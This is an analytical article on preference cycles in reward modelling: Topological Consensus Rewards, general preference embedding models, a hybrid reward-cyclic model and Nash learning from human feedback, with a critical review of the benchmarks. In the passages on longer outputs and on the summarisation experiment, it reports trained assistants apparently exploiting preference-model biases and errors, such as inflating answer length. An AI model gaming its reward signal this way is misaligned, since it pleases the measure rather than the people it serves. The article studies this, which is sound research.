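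Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards, first has the judge compare every pair of the policy's responses to a prompt. It then ranks the responses, putting any response that no other beats at the front and any response that beats no other at the back. If neither kind remains, it places the response with the most wins minus losses next and continues with the rest. The method deletes every verdict that contradicts this ranking. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which the method rescales within the set before updating the policy.

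When there is no cycle, the method deletes nothing. In a circular triad, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response has one win and one loss, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which is ranked first. If A is first, the method deletes the verdict for C over A and gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The largest gap in reward is then between A and C, with A ahead, although the judge preferred C. Plain win rates would give all three the same reward.

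Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, with several ways of turning verdicts into rewards. GPT-4.1 judged the results on Arena-Hard.

| Treatment of cycles | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 |
| Reverse a conflicting verdict | 51.0 |
| Use win rates and leave cycles in | 51.6 |
| Break cycles at random | 51.6 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 |

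The new method's lead of 1.3 points over win rates is modest, since the scores varied by about one point between repeated runs. HodgeRank fits its scores without deleting any verdicts. If the judge picks a winner in every pair, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so after rescaling they are the same rewards that win rates give. The 0.9-point gap between HodgeRank and win rates must therefore come from how they treat ties or from chance, and either could also account for much of the new method's lead.

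### Whether the deleted verdicts were errors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that cycles mostly come from random error. In their simulations, 85% of the verdicts that the method deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulations assume a true ranking and independent errors, so every cycle in them comes from error. Each simulated set also had 8 to 12 responses and an error rate of 10% to 30%, which produced cycles in about 99% of sets.

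They also argue that the judge was probably uncertain rather than firmly wrong, because reversing its conflicting verdicts worked worse than deleting them. The difference in scores is small, and we can learn little about trade-offs from the comparison. If A really beats B, B beats C and C beats A, none of the verdicts is wrong, and reversing or deleting any of them makes the data less accurate.

The judge's instructions are some indirect evidence of error. The prompt for the main training runs told the judge to put accuracy first and otherwise weight five criteria at 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. A judge that followed fixed weights exactly would produce no cycles, but with this prompt the judge produced them in 6.7% of sets. It may have made random errors, or ignored the weights and let different criteria decide different pairs.

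A low cycle rate isn't a reliable sign of better verdicts either. Of the four prompts that Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared in training, the one with the lowest cycle rate (2.3%) was the least accurate, choosing the correct response 76.8% of the time. The most accurate, at 85.7%, had a cycle rate of 6.7%. Cautious prompts lead to more ties, and ties don't form cycles under this measure.

Deleting verdicts is reasonable when a judge would often change them on a second look, but harder to justify when a cycle reflects lasting differences between raters. In the earlier Condorcet cycle, removing any one step throws out a preference that two thirds of the raters hold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may filter out valid preferences when responses excel on different attributes, and suggest looking for cycles that recur across samples.

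Developers can also keep the conflicting labels and use them to estimate how much raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each response an average score and a spread. The average scores explained 89% of the variation with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with both combined. Ranking responses by a score that penalises a wide spread reduced how often the model preferred the harmful answer on jailbreak prompts from 30.5% to 20.3%, but lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. This model still can't represent a cycle, because it always predicts that the response with the higher average score will win.

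## Preference models that can represent cycles

A general preference model predicts how two responses compare without first giving each one a score, so it can reproduce a preference cycle. In the most direct kind, developers join the prompt and both responses into one text and train a language model to predict which response people preferred. Zhang and colleagues describe one version that adds a small classifier to the language model. Another version prompts the model with the question of which of two summaries is better, and takes the preference from the model's scores for the next token.

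A model that reads both responses can compare them claim by claim, but it has to read every pair separately. K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking 64 responses takes 2,016 readings, while a scalar reward model needs only 64.

The order of the responses also affects the prediction, because a language model processes the second response in the context of the first. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues report that the predictions remain highly asymmetric. P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) may therefore not add up to 1. Averaging the predictions from the two orders fixes this but doubles the number of readings to 4,032.

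### One vector per response

Zhang and colleagues' preference embedding model (GPM) avoids both problems by reading each response once and giving it a short list of numbers, called a vector. In the smallest version, A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), and the model compares them with the formula

s(A ≻ B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, with P(A ≻ B) = σ(s(A ≻ B)).

The score s is the log-odds that A wins. Swapping the responses only reverses its sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two responses' win probabilities always add up to 1. A response compared with itself scores zero, which corresponds to a 50% probability. Larger versions use four, six or eight numbers per response, apply the formula to each pair of numbers, and add up the results. The language model still processes each response only once, so 64 responses take 64 passes, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute.

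The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If every response has the vector (r, 1), where r is its reward, the formula gives r(A) − r(B).

The vectors can be drawn as arrows in a plane. For arrows of length 1, s(A ≻ B) is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B, so A beats B if B is less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. Arrows can therefore form a cycle by going all the way around the centre. The Bradley–Terry vectors (r, 1) can't do this because they all point into the upper half of the plane.

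### Three vectors 120 degrees apart

Suppose three responses have these vectors of length 1, each 120 degrees anticlockwise from the one before:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

Then s(A ≻ B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, and the scores for B over C and C over A are the same. Each response is therefore preferred to the next 70% of the time, which forms a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three responses the same score.

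No fourth response D with a vector in this plane can beat all three. The vectors of A, B and C add up to (0, 0). Because the formula is linear, D's scores against A, B and C add up to its score against (0, 0), which is zero. So if D beats A and B, it must lose to C.

The same is true of any circular triad in the plane, whatever the lengths and angles of its vectors. For any three vectors a, b and c,

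s(B ≻ C) a + s(C ≻ A) b + s(A ≻ B) c = (0, 0).

If a GPM uses two numbers per response, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then a fourth response D's scores against the three have a positively weighted sum of zero, so D can't beat them all. The model therefore can't represent a cycle together with a Condorcet winner that beats every response in it, although a majority can easily have such preferences.

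Vectors of four numbers are enough to represent both the cycle and D's lead over A, B and C. The first two numbers represent the cycle, and A, B and C have the same values for the last two. D has zeros for the first two and, in the plane of the last two, points a quarter turn clockwise from the others. If all four vectors have length 1 and A, B and C divide their length equally between the two planes, D beats each of them 67% of the time, and each response in the cycle beats the next 61% of the time. The cycle is weaker than before because the vectors now have to represent D's lead as well.

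### How trade-offs between attributes fit in

A GPM can reproduce some of the cycles that come from comparing attributes. Suppose each plane represents one attribute, and each additional point on that attribute rotates the response's vector clockwise by a fixed angle. The plane then contributes the sine of the angle between the two responses' vectors. This is Tversky's additive difference model with a sine curve for each attribute, as long as the angles stay within a quarter turn.

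The scores from the first section show the effect. A has 4, 3 and 2 for accuracy, completeness and concision, B has 3, 2 and 4, and C has 2, 4 and 3. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a turn of 45 degrees per point, the GPM scores are:

- A over B: 0.7 × sin 45° − 0.3 × sin 90° = 0.195
- B over C: also 0.195
- C over A: 0.6 × sin 45° − 0.4 × sin 90° = 0.024

Like the square-root rater, this model produces this cycle because its curve gives large differences less than proportional weight. If each point turns the vector by less than about 41 degrees, the sine curve is close enough to a straight line that the cycle disappears and the order is A, B, C, as with a weighted sum.

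In the actual model, the weight of each plane depends on the prompt. A small component takes the prompt as input and outputs one non-negative multiplier per plane, so, for example, one plane could count for more in a coding question than in a request for a poem. The multipliers can strengthen or weaken a cycle, but they are the same for every pair of responses to a given prompt.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that planes may come to represent qualities such as helpfulness or style. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes three learned planes as roughly "helpfulness against verbosity", accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The model learns the planes from ordinary pairwise labels, which don't specify what each plane should represent.

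### What the expressiveness theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that a GPM can exactly reproduce any table of log-odds among k responses if each vector has 2k numbers. Their construction uses the vectors as a lookup table and assigns each response its own plane. In that plane, the response's first number is 1 and every other response's is 0. A response's second number in each plane is half the log-odds between it and the response assigned to that plane. Combining the two responses' entries gives the full log-odds.

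A second theorem halves the upper bound when k is even, so 100 responses need at most 100 numbers each. Zhang and colleagues trained models that use between two and eight numbers per response. Two are enough to reproduce any log-odds among three responses, but eight are too few to reproduce every possible pattern among 100.

The theorem also doesn't cover new responses. A trained GPM calculates each vector from the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, so it can't use information missing from that representation. Dong and colleagues show that a strong cycle remains detectable unless the representation introduces a large error. In the extreme case where every response has the same representation, the GPM predicts 50% for every pair.

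### Tests on constructed cycles

To test whether a GPM can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built cyclic data from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates several responses per prompt on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses in which A was better than B on one attribute, B was better than C on another, and C was better than A on a third, and used those comparisons as the preference labels. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each.

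| Attributes that decide the three pairs | Bradley–Terry accuracy | GPM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

All the Bradley–Terry results are below the two-thirds ceiling for scalar models. The GPM results show that the model can fit cycles. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar responses, because Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 passes through each small dataset and measured accuracy on that same dataset, though they report using different comparison pairs.

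The datasets don't show that any rater has cyclic preferences, because the researchers chose which attribute decided each pair. The same ratings can produce a cycle in either direction, depending on that choice. In the first section's table, A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on concision, and C beats A on completeness. If concision decides between A and B, completeness between B and C, and accuracy between A and C, every preference reverses.

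Zhang and colleagues also give two examples to argue that cycles can occur without a change of criterion. In one example, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi.

| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |

They propose that A beats B because A is more accurate, that some evaluators prefer B to C because B describes the right institution, and that others prefer C to A because C is more thorough. They describe several people with different priorities but report no votes or individual judgments. The ratings don't support the cycle either, since C has the highest average and beats both A and B under the majority-of-attributes rule. The truthfulness ratings also favour B over A, which conflicts with the proposed reason for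 preferring A.

### Results on RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues next trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, the best GPM scored 82.29% and Bradley–Terry 74.85%, a gain of 7.44 points. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the scores were 91.90% and 90.56%, a gain of 1.34 points.

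Using more numbers per response did not steadily improve the results. The 2B model scored 80.33% with two numbers, 80.43% with four, 82.29% with six and 81.00% with eight. The headline gain therefore comes from comparing the best of four GPMs with a single Bradley–Terry model, but even the GPM with two numbers scored more than five points higher than that model.

Most of that lead disappeared when Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained the models in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Their 2B Bradley–Terry model scored 79.76%, almost five points higher than in the original study, while their best 2B GPM scored 80.99%. GPM's gain therefore fell from 7.44 points to 1.23. With the 8B base model, it was 0.68 points.

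A difference in training may explain part of this change. Zhang and colleagues divided the GPM's score by 0.1 before converting it into a probability, but didn't do the same for Bradley–Terry. Huang and colleagues used the same division for all their models. They also tested GPMs with two or four numbers, but not the six-number version that had done best.

### Longer outputs after training

Because a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't measure how well it works as a training signal, Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of model to train an 8B assistant over three rounds. GPT-4-Turbo then judged the assistant's answers against its own on AlpacaEval. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

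| Preference model used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | +10% |
| GPM, 2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | +32% |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | +1% |
| GPM, 8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | +66% |

The assistants trained with a GPM won more often, but they also wrote much longer answers, and they won less often after the adjustment for length. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten, the assistant trained with the 8B GPM fell from 8.03 to 7.54, while its Bradley–Terry counterpart rose to 8.26.

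Zhang and colleagues suggest that a GPM may favour comprehensive answers because they address several aspects of a prompt. The length-controlled results and the MT-Bench score fit better with the assistant having learned to exploit the preference model's bias towards longer answers. When Zhang and colleagues added a length correction to the training method, the 2B GPM and Bradley–Terry versions had almost the same length-controlled win rate, 45.55% and 45.51%.

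The increase in length also depends on the training method. Huang and colleagues used self-play (explained in the next section) with a GPM, and after three rounds the answers were only 3% to 5% longer than at the start. Umer and colleagues got shorter answers. Starting from the same assistant as Zhang and colleagues, they reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% with an 8B GPM, compared with 41.9% for standard reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry model.

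Their method samples eight responses to a prompt and compares each with the other seven in every plane. It then rescales the results so that no plane dominates just because its scores vary more. If the variation later concentrates in one plane, a monitor reduces that plane's weight and keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

Cycles probably explain little of Umer and colleagues' gain. The method averages each response's scores against the others, and in the 120-degree example every response has one win and one equally large loss, so all the averages are zero. The rescaling and the monitor, which the Bradley–Terry comparison lacked, are more likely explanations.

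### The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model

In a plain GPM, the same vectors have to represent both overall quality and cycles. Huang and colleagues separate the two in their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which gives each response a reward r as well as a vector:

s(A ≻ B) = r(A) − r(B) + (the GPM score for A over B).

The design follows from a theorem that preferences can be split into two parts. The first is the general strength of each response, measured by its average log-odds against all the others. The second is the remainder after subtracting the difference in strength from each pair's log-odds, and it averages zero for every response. Huang and colleagues call this remainder the cyclic part, but it can be present without any cycle, as with the rater from the first section who picks A over B, B over C and A over C each 60% of the time.

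The GPM term is purely cyclic in this sense only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues checked one trained model and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). This average has length 0.53, while each individual vector has length 1, so the vectors were far from balanced. The GPM term must therefore have contributed to the general ranking too, so its size doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences were.

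Huang and colleagues also prove that a GPM needs at least two planes to represent a dominant response, meaning one that beats every member of a cycle. This agrees with the calculation above. The same theorem shows that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle for which a GPM cannot represent a dominant response.

The proof of the second half supports a weaker conclusion, that no additional vector beats every member of the cycle if the members' vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, with the same arrangement in every plane. But a model can use other vectors to represent the same cycle. The construction in the first half does this with two planes, for a cycle of any length, and allows a dominant response.

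The hybrid also adds little to what a GPM can represent. Huang and colleagues note that their model is itself a constrained GPM, with the reward and a constant as one plane. The smallest hybrid, with one reward and two vector numbers, is therefore a special case of a four-number GPM whose vectors can have any length. The hybrid's advantage is that the general ranking has its own term, so it doesn't have to share a vector of length 1 with the cycle.

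This seems to make learning easier. Huang and colleagues built sets of four responses from UltraFeedback, with three in a constructed cycle and a fourth that beat them all. The models first learned that the fourth response was best, which brought accuracy to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The smallest hybrid learned the first part faster than a four-number GPM and ended with higher accuracy. A two-number GPM failed to learn the cycle. It can get at most five of the six pairs in such a set right, the same maximum as a scalar model.

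### The hybrid's benchmark results

The main test was RewardBench 2, in which most questions have one correct response and three incorrect ones. The table gives the best version of each model.

| Model | RewardBench 2, 2B base | RewardBench 2, 8B base |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid scores higher than the better of the other two models, by 1.23 points with the 2B base and 0.85 with the 8B base. Bradley–Terry and the GPM score the same with the 8B base, so the GPM's ability to represent cycles brought no measurable benefit on this test.

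Huang and colleagues emphasize the "Ties" category, which includes several equally valid answers per question. With the 8B base, the hybrid scored 74.51% in this category and the other two scored 73.53%. These percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the difference appears to be one question.

Two changes that should have made the larger 8B hybrid worse raised its average score instead, which gives an idea of how much scores vary for other reasons. Removing the prompt-dependent multipliers raised the average by 0.37 points, and letting the vectors have any length raised it by 0.58, to 71.25%, which is higher than either complete 8B hybrid scored. A lead of 0.85 points isn't much larger than these gains.

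The results were also mixed when each model was used to train an assistant. With 2B preference models and the same self-play method, the hybrid led to a length-controlled win rate of 43.0%, compared with 40.3% for the GPM and 40.1% for Bradley–Terry. With 8B models, the GPM was slightly ahead at 41.1%, with the other two both at 40.6%.

### Cycles or added capacity

The benchmark gains are poor evidence that the new models succeed by representing cycles. RewardBench has only two responses per prompt, too few for a cycle, and most RewardBench 2 questions only require the model to put the correct response first. A scalar reward model could in principle get every such question right on either benchmark, so any advantage of a GPM or hybrid must come from how well it learns from the training data. The ability to represent cycles could help only indirectly.

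A scalar model has to compromise when its training data contain cycles, which may distort what it learns about other responses. A model that can fit the cycles avoids those compromises. But the extra numbers, the multipliers and the limit on vector length also change how a model learns, even when the data contain no cycles. The experiments don't separate these effects from any benefit of fitting cycles.

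Similar models for other kinds of data have brought very small gains. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) combines a difference in strength with an interaction between two vectors, much as the hybrid does. It compares this model with Bradley–Terry on data from joke ratings, an election, a fighting game and two sets of sushi preferences. Accuracy rose by between 0.02 and 0.26 percentage points, which was less than the variation between test splits.

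However, failing to represent cycles may barely lower a model's accuracy. In a made-up example from Duan and colleagues, a transitive model predicts the wrong winner for two of eight pairs, but accuracy falls only from 66.7% to 64.6% because those two pairs have fewer comparisons than the others. A small gain in average accuracy could therefore reflect a large improvement on the few pairs that belong to cycles.

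Extra flexibility also has a drawback when the preferences contain no cycles. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares two ways to estimate preferences that come from one score per response. The first estimates each pair separately from its own labels. The second estimates one score per response, using the labels from every pair that includes that response. For K responses, the upper bound on the largest error is about √K times as large for the first method as for the second.

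With 100 responses and 100 labels per pair, their formulas limit the largest error, with 95% confidence, to about 25 percentage points for separate estimates and 4 for scores. These are upper limits, so the actual errors could differ by less. A policy trained against the less accurate estimates has larger errors to exploit. A GPM's largest error should fall between the two, because it also combines information across pairs through each response's vector.

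A better test would use groups of three responses for which the same raters had judged every pair several times. Researchers could train a GPM and a scalar model of similar size, with the same scaling of scores, and test them on new groups. If the GPM does better because it can represent cycles, its advantage should be concentrated in groups where raters repeat the same cycle and largely disappear elsewhere. Researchers could also look for cycles in the GPM's predictions and ask raters to judge those responses. Cycles that raters don't confirm would be errors that a scalar model can't make.

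## Nash learning from human feedback

A developer whose preference model can represent cycles still has to decide which response the assistant should give. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then whichever response the assistant always gives, most raters prefer another. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the assistant to choose among the responses at random, with probabilities set so that raters would not prefer the results of any other way of choosing more than half the time.

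### The preference game

NLHF treats training as a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and the first policy's payoff is the preference probability, the chance that a rater prefers its response. The second policy gets the remainder, so the two payoffs always add up to 1. When policies π and π′ choose their responses at random, P(π ≻ π′) is the average preference probability over the responses they might give. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

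π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

If both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching to another, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

Cycles don't prevent an equilibrium from existing, because policies can randomise. In 1928 von Neumann studied two-player games with finitely many options and payoffs that add up to a constant. He proved that if the players may choose at random, the payoffs they can each guarantee themselves add up to that constant. The preference game is the same for both players, so each can guarantee the same amount, which must be one half. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half its comparisons on average against any rival.

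Voting theorists already knew this idea as maximal lotteries, which Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with introducing and Fishburn with developing. A maximal lottery picks an election winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that, on average, voters never prefer the outcome of a different lottery. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, the equilibrium of the preference game is a maximal lottery.

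### Solving the example

In the earlier example for scalar reward models, raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. The margins over an even split are 30, 10 and 20 percentage points. Let a, b and c be the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C.

A rival that always gives A gains 0.3 whenever the policy gives B and loses 0.2 whenever it gives C. The rival's average gain is zero when 0.3b = 0.2c. The same condition for rivals that always give B or always give C requires 0.1c = 0.3a and 0.2a = 0.1b. Since a + b + c = 1, the solution is a = 1/6, b = 1/3 and c = 1/2.

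Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets the least because B and C are nearly even, and C gets the most because A beats B by so much. Oddly, if raters came to prefer A to B 90% of the time instead of 80%, A's probability would fall from 1/6 to 1/7. A would then do better against a policy that often gives B, so the equilibrium puts more probability on C, which beats A.

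The next table compares the equilibrium with three other policies. Ordinary reward training on evenly balanced comparisons leads to roughly the half-and-half policy.

| Policy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Always C | 70% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Half A, half C | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

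The equilibrium has the highest worst-case win rate, but it never wins more than half its comparisons against any of these rivals. The half-and-half policy does better than the equilibrium against both A and B. Choosing the equilibrium makes sense if the result against the toughest rival matters most, but less sense if the rival could be any of the three.

### The pull towards a reference policy

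A preference model is most reliable for responses like those in its training data. Munos and colleagues therefore penalise each player for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model before preference training. They subtract τ times the KL divergence from each player's payoff, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium, in which each response's probability is proportional to

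μ(y) × e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

This is the formula for ordinary reward training, except that it replaces each response's fixed score with the response's win rate against the policy itself. That win rate changes as the policy changes.

If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are about 28%, 24% and 48%. At τ = 0.01 they are about 17%, 32% and 51%, close to the solution without a penalty.

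### How Nash-MD works

Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent. Each update has a step size η and three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by giving each response a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Calculate each response's win rate against this mixture.
3. Multiply each response's probability in the mixture by e^(η × win rate), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is the new policy.

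Suppose that in the example, η is 1 and the policy and the reference both start with equal probabilities for A, B and C. A and C each win 53% of comparisons with the mixture, and B wins 43%. The first update therefore raises A and C to about 34% each and lowers B to 31%. In the second update, C gains more than A because A's win rate depends on beating B, which is now less common.

With a step size that shrinks over time, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the final policy, whereas many older algorithms for such games guarantee only that the average of the policies from all updates approaches the equilibrium. Using that average would require storing many copies of a large model.

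The guarantee is weak for short training runs. With the values from the summarisation experiment below, τ = 0.008 and 10,000 updates, the bound on the divergence is 12.5. For three responses that start out equally likely, the divergence is at most 1.1 even before training.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical version uses samples. The policy generates one response, the mixture generates another, and the preference model compares them. Training makes the policy's response more likely if it probably wins and less likely if it probably loses, with a correction for distance from the reference. Munos and colleagues sample from an approximation of the mixture in step 1 by combining the two models' scores for each next token.

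### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons. It matched human preferences on about 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for a scalar reward model of the same size. They then trained smaller policies for 10,000 updates each, varying how much of the reference policy they mixed into the opponent. They used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, to compare the policies, with 2,000 samples per pair.

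| Share of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% (reference only) | 14.8% |

The policy trained with a 12.5% share beat every other policy in the experiment. A policy trained only against the reference did far worse, perhaps because it learned to exploit the preference model's errors about that one opponent. But the results don't change smoothly. The drop from 59.8% to 51.9% and the rise to 56.1% both exceed the sampling error of about two points, so differences between training runs probably matter too.

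The comparison with RLHF is also uneven because the two methods used different learned models. No people judged the final summaries. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show how to implement NLHF, not to prove that it is better.

### Why self-play can circle

The simplest way to play the game is self-play, in which the policy's opponent is a copy of itself. One policy is enough because both players have the same options and goals. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced one such method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). The policy produces several attempts at a task, and each attempt's reward is the share of the others that it beats.

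When preferences form a cycle, self-play keeps changing the responses that the policy is trained to beat. The policy's most common response can go from A to C to B and back to A, as it can when developers keep retraining a reward model on new comparisons.

We can show that the policy never gets closer to the equilibrium. Let e(y) be response y's win rate against the current policy minus one half. Without a penalty, each update multiplies the probability of y by e^(ηe(y)) and rescales. If the equilibrium π* uses every response, an update changes the KL divergence from π* to the policy by

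log Σ π(y)e^(ηe(y)) − η Σ π*(y)e(y).

The second sum is zero because π* wins exactly half its comparisons with any policy over these responses. The first term can't be negative, because the average of e(y) under the policy is zero (a policy wins half its comparisons with itself) and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. So every update either moves the policy away from the equilibrium or leaves the distance unchanged. In the example, the policy spirals outwards unless it starts at the equilibrium.

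The average of the policies can still approach the equilibrium if the steps are small enough, because the policy circles around it. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy also pulls the circling policy inwards.

### Later methods

Most later methods change how the policy reaches the equilibrium. Self-Play Preference Optimization for language models (SPPO, 2024) is a different method from SPO but uses a similar self-play update. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO, 2024) collects new comparisons of the policy's responses in each round and trains directly on them.

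*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) compares the guarantees for several of these methods. The guarantees for SPO, SPPO and ONPO, a 2025 method, cover only the average policy. Those for Nash-MD, INPO and MPO cover the final policy, though INPO's depends on an unverified assumption.

In each update, EGPO first takes a trial step against the current policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the trial policy. The policy thus responds to where its opponent is heading, which counteracts the circling. With exact win rates and a penalty of strength β, each update multiplies the bound on the KL divergence by 1 − ηβ. Noise in the win rates adds a constant error but doesn't slow the convergence.

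The proof requires small steps, with η at most 1/(β + 2K + 1) for K possible responses. For 100 responses and β = 0.1, halving the bound takes about 1,400 updates, and a language model has far more than 100 possible responses. The guarantee is therefore more useful as a reason to expect stable training than as a prediction of how long training takes.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter assistant with each of six methods. They used a separate preference model both to provide the training signal and to evaluate the results.

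| Method | Best win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% |
| Nash-MD, new implementation | 72.9% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 72.8% |
| MPO | 71.9% |
| Second self-play variant | 66.8% |
| Nash-MD, sampled version from 2023 | 55.2% |

EGPO also beat every other method in direct comparisons, though its win rate against MPO was only 51% to 53%. The two versions of Nash-MD differ by almost 18 points, more than the gap between any two of the other methods. The implementation of an algorithm can evidently matter more than the choice of algorithm. The judge was the same model used to train the policies, so the results measure how well each method does by that model's preferences. People might judge the responses differently.

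Work in 2026 has extended the approach beyond text. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play to train image generators, with penalties for moving away from both the original model and the previous version. Colaço Carr and colleagues extend the preference game to tasks with long sequences of actions, such as controlling a simulated robot. They prove that a policy based only on the current state can do as well as one based on the full history. Their algorithm doesn't converge either, so at the end it trains one policy to imitate the average behaviour of all the earlier ones.

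### When the equilibrium mixes responses

Liu and colleagues prove that, as the penalty for leaving the reference policy shrinks to zero, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They assume that no two responses tie.

If an equilibrium policy always gives one response, no other response can beat it, so without ties it beats all the others and is a Condorcet winner. Conversely, a Condorcet winner wins more than half its comparisons against any policy that ever gives something else, so no such policy can be an equilibrium. An equilibrium policy that gives more than one response must use at least three, because with only two, it would always give the better one.

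A cycle alone is therefore not enough to cause mixing. In the earlier example where a fourth response D narrowly beats all three members of a cycle, the equilibrium policy always chooses D. Even when the equilibrium is mixed, some responses in a cycle can have zero probability. Liu and colleagues give an example of four responses that form a single loop, in which three have probability one third each and the fourth has zero.

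They also estimate how rarely a Condorcet winner exists. As before, they assume that m labelers draw their rankings independently from a Luce model with bounded weights. For n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner is then roughly proportional to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The probability falls like 1/√n for three labelers and n^(−2/3) for five, and approaches 1/n for large odd panels. Liu and colleagues conclude that NLHF will usually produce varied responses, while reward training without a penalty tends to collapse to one.

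The rate describes very large n, and the explicit upper bound behind it is extremely loose. With three labelers and equal weights, the bound drops below 100% only at about 10³⁰ responses. Their simulations confirm that the real probability falls much sooner, but the theorem is of little use for estimating it at a realistic number of responses.

Like the cycle-probability theorem, the result also depends on the chance make-up of a small panel. In the full population, the response with the largest weight is a Condorcet winner. If a preference model learned the population's preferences accurately, NLHF without a penalty would collapse to that response too.

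### Sensitivity to small changes

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the mix of raters, unlike a reward-maximising policy. In their earlier example with three types of rater, the three responses get equal probability when the types are equally common. If one type falls from 33% to 30% of raters and the others grow equally, the probabilities shift only to 35%, 35% and 30%.

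Without a penalty, a small change in preferences can also change the equilibrium a lot. In the four-response example, D beats the others with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the equilibrium always gives D. If the response that D beats with 51% won that comparison with 51% instead, D's probability would drop from 100% to 25%. The response that now beats D would get 50%, and another member of the original cycle would get the remaining 25%. Researchers would need about 5,000 judgments of that pair to tell the two cases apart reliably.

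The penalty smooths out such jumps, because a difference of two points has little effect when τ is much larger than 0.02. But a large τ also keeps the policy close to the reference, so the result depends less on what raters prefer.

If the list contains two copies of A, a maximal lottery splits A's probability between them and changes nothing else. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change the lottery even when they are almost identical. For language models, near-duplicates are the more relevant case.

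### Whether cycles explain the gains

NLHF can outperform ordinary RLHF for reasons unrelated to preference cycles. Its preference model takes both responses as input together, and in the summarisation experiment it was slightly more accurate than the reward model. The policy also trains against an opponent that changes as the policy improves.

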